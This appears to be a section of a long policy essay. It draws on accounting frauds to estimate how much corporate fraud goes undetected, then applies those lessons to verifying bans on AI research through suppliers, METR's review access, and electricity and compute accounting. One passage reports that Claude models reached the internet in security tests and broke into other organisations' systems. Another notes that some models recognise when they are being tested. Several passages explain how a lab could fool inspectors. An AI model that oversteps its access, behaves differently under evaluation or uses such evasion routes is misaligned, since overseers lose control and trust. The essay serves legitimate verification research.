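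Suppose that 6% of Andersen's former clients turn out to have been committing fraud, compared with 2% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra attention exposed all of it among the former clients, then ordinary scrutiny exposes only a third. In general,

$$P(\text{caught} \mid \text{fraud}) = \frac{\text{share of other companies caught}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients caught}}.$$

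The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They used four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Estimated share caught in normal times |
|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to expose | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 0.34 |
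| Shareholder class actions | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 0.52 |

Their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the two lowest figures, because they thought new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of misconduct. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10% of large companies, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

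One of the calculation's two assumptions, that fraud was about equally common in both groups, seems to hold. On eight measures for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. But the ratio for class actions was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases that test is too weak to be very reassuring.

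The other assumption, that the extra attention exposed every fraud, is almost certainly false. The researchers argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because any fraud still hidden among Andersen's former clients would mean the true detection rate is lower than they estimated.

The 10% is a plausible estimate but not a safe minimum, because the count for Andersen's former clients could also be too high. Intense suspicion can lead to accusations against companies that committed no fraud, and a nervous new auditor may correct a borderline entry that the previous one would reasonably have accepted. Either would make hidden fraud look more common than it is.

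Some of the individual figures also depend heavily on which companies are included. The 0.29 is based on 21 cases, and it rises to 0.59 if communications and transport companies are left out. The figure for corrected accounts stayed between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers removed. Using the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 would lower the estimated share of companies committing fraud from 10% to about 7%.

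The estimate that two-thirds of frauds stay hidden cannot be applied directly to forged bank letters, because it too uses a broad definition of "fraud". Almost all the class actions settled without a finding of intent, and about a third of those in the researchers' earlier study concerned a failure to tell shareholders about some other offence. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had not disclosed that its revenue depended on price fixing.

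Other estimates differ a good deal. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. In *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020) used a statistical model built from past enforcement cases to estimate that 22.3% of listed US companies were misreporting in an average year in ways that regulators could punish. They put the average violation at 3.1 years, longer than the ACFE's median for financial statement fraud but well short of Satyam's eight years.

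## Finding outside holders of an AI lab's records

At Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard, banks knew the true balances, and the auditors could have learned them by asking properly. An AI lab also leaves records with outsiders, such as the companies that sell it chips and rent it data centres. If governments agreed to stop some kinds of AI research, inspectors would need those records to show each government that labs elsewhere had stopped.

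Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his colleagues drafted such an agreement in 2025. It would control AI chips and also ban some research, because better algorithms and training data could keep AI advancing even if nobody got more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with the ban, but leaves open exactly which research it would cover. Labs with the skills and equipment for banned research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, but could keep running their existing models for customers.

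Voluntary limits raise the same problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow down. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

### What inspectors could ask a lab for

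Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. One of the simplest is to require the lab to keep records of its meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and to hand over whichever ones the inspectors request. Scher thinks labs would accept this more readily than permanent inspectors, but it would provide weaker evidence. A lab could forge the requested records, as Equity Funding's staff did with policy files once they knew which ones the auditors wanted.

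A signed ledger of the lab's code would help inspectors detect whether the lab had altered its records. Typically, a program turns the code into a short fingerprint, which the lab signs and deposits with the inspectors. If someone changes the code later, it no longer matches the fingerprint. The ledger wouldn't reveal anything the lab left out from the start.

Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is active or planned. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts and punishes false statements. Scher considers this cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Wirecard's finance chief signed a description of the partner business, and EY accepted it. But the statements might be useful when somebody refuses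 to sign. In 1973 the chairman of Equity Funding would not deny the rumours under oath, and the company collapsed within a week.

Resident auditors would work inside the lab full time, as federal inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could collect a file minutes after choosing it, but much of what they read would come from the lab's own systems.

An AI system could also screen all the lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors about possible violations without showing them the lab's secrets. Scher thinks it would be difficult for inspectors to make sure that the review happened every time it should, and that the reviewing AI was competent, hard to trick and not working against them. The first requirement is a completeness problem, because even a perfect reviewer would miss violations in code it never received.

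Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting secret projects. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international version might also offer asylum to informants and their families. Likewise, in the ACFE's survey, tips exposed far more frauds than audits did.

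### Accounting for the chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' task in two. Inspectors must check that a lab's declared computing follows the rules and that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. The second check requires accounting for all the chips in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of bookkeeping for known data centres. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors test the entries, perhaps by re-running some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

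To find the chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count what is there and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings, because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement must also say which chips count and how much computing makes a violation possible. The paper covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards. It also doesn't assess legal or sovereignty objections, which could matter a great deal. EY blamed Singapore's bank secrecy laws for its failure to get an answer about Wirecard's money.

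Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hardware layers need much more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state, but governments could set up the other three fairly soon. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

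### Who else has a copy

Satyam's auditors should have asked who else had a copy of each document and whether the company could have changed the one they saw. The table covers the same two questions for a lab's main records. Scher mentions tracing chip rentals and hiring through financial intelligence, and Baker and colleagues discuss power measurements. The other entries are inferences from how companies ordinarily buy equipment and pay staff.

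| Record | Who else may have a copy | Can the lab alter that copy? | Fraud that shows the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs (which chips ran what, and when) | A cloud company, for rented chips; perhaps nobody, for chips the lab owns | Not the cloud company's own logs | Equity Funding, whose staff rebuilt a year of journals |
| Code history | A hosting company, if the lab uses one; an inspector who took an earlier copy | Perhaps the hosted copy, but not the inspector's | Satyam, where staff with an administrator's login could add invoices with no work behind them |
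| Chip inventory | Chip makers, server suppliers, data centre owners | No, unless the supplier helps | ZZZZ Best, where a supplier on the board helped fake delivery records |
| Cloud bills | The cloud company | Only a copy that the lab passes on | Parmalat, whose auditors apparently got the bank's letter from the client |
| Electricity bills and meter readings | The power company, the data centre owner | Only a copy that the lab passes on | Wirecard, where a trustee stood between the auditor and the bank |
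| Payroll | Banks, tax authorities, pension funds | Only a copy that the lab passes on | Satyam, which left real borrowing out of its ledger |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | It can't change what they know, but it can put pressure on them | ZZZZ Best, which paid Norman Rothberg to keep quiet |

A large lab has many counterparties to ask for records. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic that includes deals for $500 billion of computing. Each supplier in deals of that size keeps its own contracts, invoices and delivery records.

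The electricity row needs an extra step if the lab rents its building, because the landlord may be the power company's customer. An inspector who asks only the landlord repeats EY's mistake at Wirecard. The landlord should authorise the power company to answer the inspector directly.

But these outsiders mostly know quantities. At Parmalat, the question that mattered was whether an account existed, and Bank of America could answer it. A cloud company may be able to confirm that a lab used a thousand chips for a week, and a power company can say how much electricity a building drew, but neither figure shows whether the work was legal. The best evidence of that is in the job logs and the code, and the lab may have the only copy of those.

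Inspectors can partly solve this by becoming outside holders themselves. If they take dated copies of the logs and code from the first day of an agreement, they can later check whether anyone has changed the old entries.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside reviewers already examine AI labs, though not for compliance with a research ban. In August 2026, Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend.

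In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its own conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

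With that access, the reviewers could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was true or whether Anthropic had left anything out. An auditor in the same position would have the client's internal accounts but no bank statements.

METR got much further in a separate project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in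 Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

The extra access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the report's early warning threshold.

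So a reviewer can learn something important from documents the lab supplies. In this case, though, Anthropic had written down its doubts and let METR read them. A lab hiding research would be unlikely to do either.

Readers outside Anthropic have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That worry is legitimate, and METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they affected. Larry Gray's confidentiality letters at ZZZZ Best were far worse, because they stopped him from asking questions.

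Gyges considers the arrangement worthless as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has only about 35 employees, and it refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its government supervisors away.

METR has reached conclusions that a captive reviewer would not, which answers part of this. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. After Gyges wrote in September, METR also published its disagreement about the warning threshold. The point about ending access is harder to answer. At Parmalat, the finance chief ended Deloitte's work in Argentina when a partner there asked too many questions. To prevent that, a binding agreement would have to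 give inspectors a right to stay.

### Where a lab differs from the five companies

The frauds mostly involved recording things that didn't exist, whereas a lab breaking a ban would leave real things out of its records. An inspector who examined a thousand declared computing jobs might find every one genuine and would still miss any job that wasn't on the list. The inspector has to start from an outside record. If a supplier says it delivered 10,000 chips and the lab's inventory lists 9,500, the lab must explain the other 500. This works only for suppliers the inspector knows about, just as Satyam's auditors could have found its hidden borrowing only through the right bank accounts.

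A lab can miss incidents in its own records even when it is trying to find them all. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. METR's request led to the discovery even though METR hadn't known what was missing, so it helps for inspectors to ask for whole categories of records.

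Hidden research also doesn't create a growing shortfall in the accounts. Equity Funding had to invent more policies each year to pay for the old ones, and Satyam had about two weeks of real cash left when Ramalinga Raju confessed. A lab pays for secret research with real money and may get something valuable in return. It could stop at any time and keep what it had learned, so inspectors can't count on a financial collapse to expose the research.

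The nearest thing to a cash shortage might be an AI model that is better than the lab's declared work can explain. Scher suggests having outsiders test a lab's models for such gains. Researchers are still poor at predicting how much a given amount of computing will improve a model, and some models recognise when they are being tested, so an unexpected gain would be only a reason to investigate.

A state may also control both the lab and the outsiders who hold its records. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating would come from well-resourced governments. A government protecting a secret project might have influence over the power company, the tax office and the domestic cloud company, in which case asking all three would be little better than asking one.

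The earlier likelihood ratio shows how much difference this makes. Assume for simplicity that true records always agree, and that false ones always agree if the state controls the custodians. Let $q$ be the chance that it controls all of them, and give each independent custodian a 5% chance of matching a false record anyway. When $k$ custodians agree with the lab, the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,0.05^k}.$$

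At $q = 0.1$, one custodian gives a ratio of about 7 and three give about 10. The ratio can't exceed $1/q$, which is 10, however many custodians the inspectors ask. If each of the three instead had an independent 10% chance of being under the state's control, their agreement would give a ratio of more than 300. Inspectors should therefore look for custodians in different countries, such as a foreign chip maker, before adding more domestic ones.

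The harm could also come sooner. Parmalat's forged letter went undetected for nine months. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in nine months as it used to make in eighteen. With yearly checks, a violation that began at a random time would go on for an average of six months before the next check. A delay like KPMG's eight-week wait for the Philippine banks would also matter much more here, so an agreement should set deadlines for outside custodians as well as for labs.

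Finally, automated research leaves fewer people who could talk. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and possibly all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. The list that Mowshowitz reproduces already has Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20. The 95% is probably too high, since as many as 300 people at Parmalat knew about the double billing and no tip ended that fraud.

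AI systems leave transcripts of their work, and Scher notes that watching these systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But the lab keeps the transcripts, whereas a former employee can take what they know to an outsider, as Ronald Secrist did when he told the analyst Ray Dirks about Equity Funding. Inspectors would need their own copies of the transcripts to make up for losing witnesses like Secrist.

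### Whether cross-checking is worth it

Supporters of cross-checking can point out that a big AI project takes thousands of chips, a great deal of power, and contracts with many suppliers. To hide one, a lab would have to keep its false records consistent with those of every outsider involved, and a single honest outsider might expose it. The forgers in the five frauds had an easier job and still made mistakes. Equity Funding never matched its two subsidiaries' books, and Satyam's false invoices did not correspond to any projects.

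An agreement could also attach consequences to missing answers. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors may assume the worst when someone refuses. KPMG had no such power at Wirecard, where its report that it could not verify information had no consequences until EY had to sign the accounts.

However, genuine records sometimes don't match. If each pair of genuine records has a 98% chance of matching, an inspector who compares fifty independent pairs has a 64% chance of finding at least one mismatch at a lab that has done nothing wrong. The inspector therefore learns less from the number of mismatches than from whether the lab can explain them and whether the outside custodian confirms the explanation.

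Sceptics' more serious objection is that the most important research may be too small to find. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations used in two large AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Baker and colleagues' proposal applies to projects hundreds of times larger.

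Deciding what inspectors should verify is also hard. Parmalat's claim to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America was specific enough that one phone call could disprove it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or disprove. She was writing about safety claims, but a promise to do no banned research has the same weakness unless the agreement defines that research precisely.

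Scher's best reply to the point about size is that small experiments often mislead. Industry researchers report that many ideas work well at first and then fail in larger models. A lab wanting to use a secret discovery would usually have to test it on far more chips, and inspectors could look for undeclared methods when they review training on the large clusters they monitor. The threat of prison would also discourage many people. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

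This reply is convincing for computing that inspectors can see, but it fails for secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Cross-checking therefore looks well worth doing for a limit on large training runs, where suppliers in several countries can confirm the quantities. It would add little for a ban on small experiments, where inspectors would have to rely mainly on people willing to talk.

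## A worked check of one AI computing cluster

Electricity use is one of the things an outsider can confirm, and a large cluster of chips uses a lot of electricity. In this invented example, an inspector compares a lab's log of what its chips did with the power company's record of how much electricity the building used.

The lab declares 10,000 chips over 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Its log shows the chips in use for 5.0 million of those and idle for 2.2 million. Suppose that a chip, along with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW) in use and 0.4 kW when idle. In gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours), the expected electricity is

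$$5.0 \times 1.4 + 2.2 \times 0.4 = 7.88.$$

The utility reports 9.0 GWh, which is 1.12 GWh more than the log accounts for. A chip working while logged as idle would use an extra 1.0 kW, so the excess corresponds to about 1.12 million undeclared chip-hours, or 15.6% of the cluster's capacity.

This assumes the hidden work ran on declared chips. If it ran on chips the lab never declared, each chip would add the full 1.4 kW, and the same excess would come to 0.8 million chip-hours, or about 1,100 extra chips running all month. The inspector would have to count the chips to find out which it was.

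### Checking the power figures

The 1.4 kW is realistic for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis publishes "all-in" power figures per chip, which include cooling and the rest of the server. Its *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kW, its *NVIDIA B200* gives 1.71 kW for a newer chip, and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kW. If the lab's chips were all B200s, the expected electricity use would be about 9.4 GWh, and the lab's actual use would be too low.

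These are rated figures, as SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* explains, and real chips usually draw less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed measurements from servers with eight H100s. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kW, but the highest average during any training job was 7.79 kW, and an idle server drew 1.8 kW. That is about 0.97 kW per working chip and 0.23 kW per idle one, before cooling.

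Estimates of how much power the building itself uses vary too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) puts computing equipment at up to 90% of a site's load, while an NVIDIA budget for a 100-megawatt site includes 20 megawatts for overhead. With 20% overhead, the measured figures become about 1.22 kW in use and 0.28 kW idle.

The inspector would then expect only 6.7 GWh, and the excess would correspond to 2.4 million chip-hours. But the log has only 2.2 million idle chip-hours, and running every chip all month would take only 8.8 GWh. So the same bill could mean no hidden work or more hidden work than the declared chips could have done, depending on which published figures the inspector used.

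Measuring this cluster while it runs known jobs would be better than relying on a general model. Newkirk and colleagues' best general model was off by 11.4% on average, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on the manufacturer's rating. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, an honest lab's cluster would exceed its expected electricity use by 14% or more, as this one did, about one month in six. The error might be smaller over a month of varied jobs, because some of the errors would cancel out. If measuring the cluster itself reduced the average error to 3%, an honest lab would almost never show an excess this large.

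### Innocent explanations

Even with good power figures, the inspector should consider several innocent causes before suspecting hidden research:

| Possible cause | How much of the 1.12 GWh it could explain | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| Programs stayed loaded on idle chips | About 0.14 GWh, for H100s | How long was a program loaded on each idle chip? |
| Overhead was 20% of the site's load, not 10% | About 0.99 GWh | What do separate meters on the cooling equipment show? |
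| The bill covered 31 days | About 0.26 GWh | When exactly did the utility read the meter? |
| The log left out crashed and restarted jobs | Perhaps 0.9 GWh | Which jobs failed, and how did the lab record them? |
| Other equipment shared the meter | All of it, at a steady 1.6 megawatts | Which circuits does the meter cover, and who uses them? |
| Some chips were newer models | All of it, if B200s did about 72% of the work | Which models did the supplier deliver? |
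| Chips burned power to protect the grid | Depends on the settings | Does the cluster have this feature, and when did it run? |

Chips often sit idle with a program loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 chips at a university for 31 days. While a program was loaded, the chips did almost nothing 19.7% of the time and used 10.7% of their energy in those periods. In a separate test, power draw was still high after 34 minutes of inactivity.

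The extra power per chip is small, though. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) measured an H100 at 71.8 watts with nothing loaded and 121.7 watts with a program open but inactive. Over all 2.2 million idle hours, with 20% added for overhead, that difference explains only an eighth of the excess.

The 0.9 GWh for failed jobs comes from the same NVIDIA budget, which allows 10% of a site's power for failures, restarts and saving progress. The last cause in the table is the "power burner" described in NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. When thousands of chips stop work together, the sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid, so the burner keeps them drawing electricity without doing useful work, then reduces the draw gradually. Users can adjust the settings, so an inspector should ask for those as well as a record of when the burner ran.

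A dishonest lab could pick several of these causes and make them add up to exactly 1.12 GWh, so the inspector should test each one separately. If the lab blames the cooling, for example, the excess should also appear on the cooling meter and probably be larger in hot weather.

### Getting a reading the lab can't arrange

The steps that would have helped with the five frauds apply here too:

1. Before seeing the reading, write down the power figures and the mismatch that will trigger an inquiry. The limit shouldn't be too tight. If an honest lab would cross it one month in 50, twelve monthly checks would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. Include a limit for using too little electricity, since that could mean that the lab has another source of power.

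2. Have the lab hand over its job log every day, and choose which month to check only after the logs for that month are fixed. Equity Funding's staff could forge files because they knew which ones the auditors wanted. A lab can read its own meter, so it could still adjust a log to match, but daily deadlines would give it less time.

3. Get the reading directly from the utility, by the hour if possible. Satyam's forged monthly bank statements show why the lab's own copy of the bill isn't enough.

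4. Find out who owns the meter, who holds the account and whether the site has any other power supply. A generator producing about 1.6 megawatts all month would supply the entire 1.12 GWh. The utility would then truthfully report 7.88 GWh, exactly as expected. Baker and colleagues recommend looking for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and checking whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building fit the reported power. Fuel suppliers could also say how much they delivered.

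### What the total misses

Eight chips that secretly ran all month while the log showed them as idle would add 5,760 kilowatt-hours, or 0.07% of the expected total. Even if the whole comparison were accurate to within 1%, which is optimistic, about 109 chips could run all month undetected. With the 11.4% error of Newkirk and colleagues' model, the number rises to about 1,250.

The finding that Scher cites about Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that eight chips are enough for a lot of research. It comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 innovations. The Transformer, the design on which both models are built, was one of those that needed fewer than eight H100s. Its inventors used eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A single H100 running at half its top speed could repeat all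 their published experiments in about a day.

Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The computing power required is also rising, and if the trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. A thousand chips running secretly all month would add 9% to this cluster's expected electricity use. An inspector whose estimate had a 1% error would notice the increase, but one whose estimate had an 11% error might not. But Barnett points out that researchers with few chips would probably find ways to use less computing power.

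The lab could also hide much more work by lying about what its chips were doing. Suppose it logs the 1.12 million secret chip-hours as answering customers' questions. It now declares 6.12 million hours in use and 1.08 million idle, so the inspector expects

$$6.12 \times 1.4 + 1.08 \times 0.4 = 9.0 \text{ GWh},$$

and the bill matches. Any lab that knows the formula can do this. The electricity check is still useful, because it forces the lab to invent a description for work that it could otherwise have left out of the log.

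### Compute accounting

To test those descriptions, an inspector needs a broader method called compute accounting. The inspector works out how much computing a cluster did, then checks that the jobs the lab declared account for nearly all of it. The electricity calculation is a crude version of this method that relies on the lab's own figures for how long its jobs took.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to improve on it. One is to estimate how long each job should have taken if the lab ran it efficiently:

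$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{operations the job needed}}{\text{operations per chip-hour at top speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

At top speed, an H100 can do about $3.56 \times 10^{18}$ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) an hour in a number format often used for training. Suppose the lab says that a training run needed $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations and took 5.0 million chip-hours. Training commonly reaches 50% utilisation, meaning that the job achieves half of the chips' top speed. At that rate, the run should have taken 3.9 million chip-hours, and the lab would have to explain the other 1.1 million. At 40% utilisation, it should have taken 4.9 million, which accounts for nearly all the chip-hours reported.

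So an honest lab with slow code could look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help such labs make their code more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the labs would save on electricity. A dishonest lab could also add unnecessary operations to its code to make a job seem larger, so someone would have to read the code.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare it with the number the declared jobs needed. But training programs often repeat calculations because that can be quicker than fetching stored results. An agreement would have to limit the repeats, or a lab could pass off secret work as repetition.

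Inspectors could also compare how power use changes over time with the pattern expected from each job. In Newkirk and colleagues' data, power use stayed fairly steady while training an image classifier but rose and fell sharply while training language models. The utility's meter may not show these patterns, because NVIDIA's newer power supplies store energy in capacitors, which remove most of the rapid changes before they reach the grid. The sensors would therefore have to be between the power supply and the chips. Measuring individual chips might mean redesigning the servers, so a meter for each server would be a reasonable compromise.

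Scher and Thiergart expect that jobs will be difficult to identify from power use alone if a government is trying to hide them. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of job's power use looks like. Even so, a lab might be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected pattern.

### Finding out what the chips were doing

Inspectors can get more direct evidence by rerunning parts of the declared jobs. The lab saves its progress at regular intervals, and inspectors pick random sections, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. If 1.12 million of the 6.12 million declared chip-hours are false, 15 sections chosen in proportion to chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including a false one. If the false work used only eight chips, inspectors would need about 2,600 sections for the same chance. Both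 figures apply only if repeating a false section always exposes it, but a lab might write code that loads results it prepared earlier instead of computing them. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

Inspectors could also record a random sample of the data passing between the chips and check that it fits the declared jobs. For training jobs, they could review the code for undeclared methods, as Scher suggests.

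Scher and Thiergart also propose making some kinds of work impractical instead of trying to detect them. Training a large model across many chips requires the chips to exchange far more data than answering users in text does. Inspectors could divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The lab could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently train one model across the whole cluster. An experiment on eight chips would be unaffected because it would fit inside a single group.
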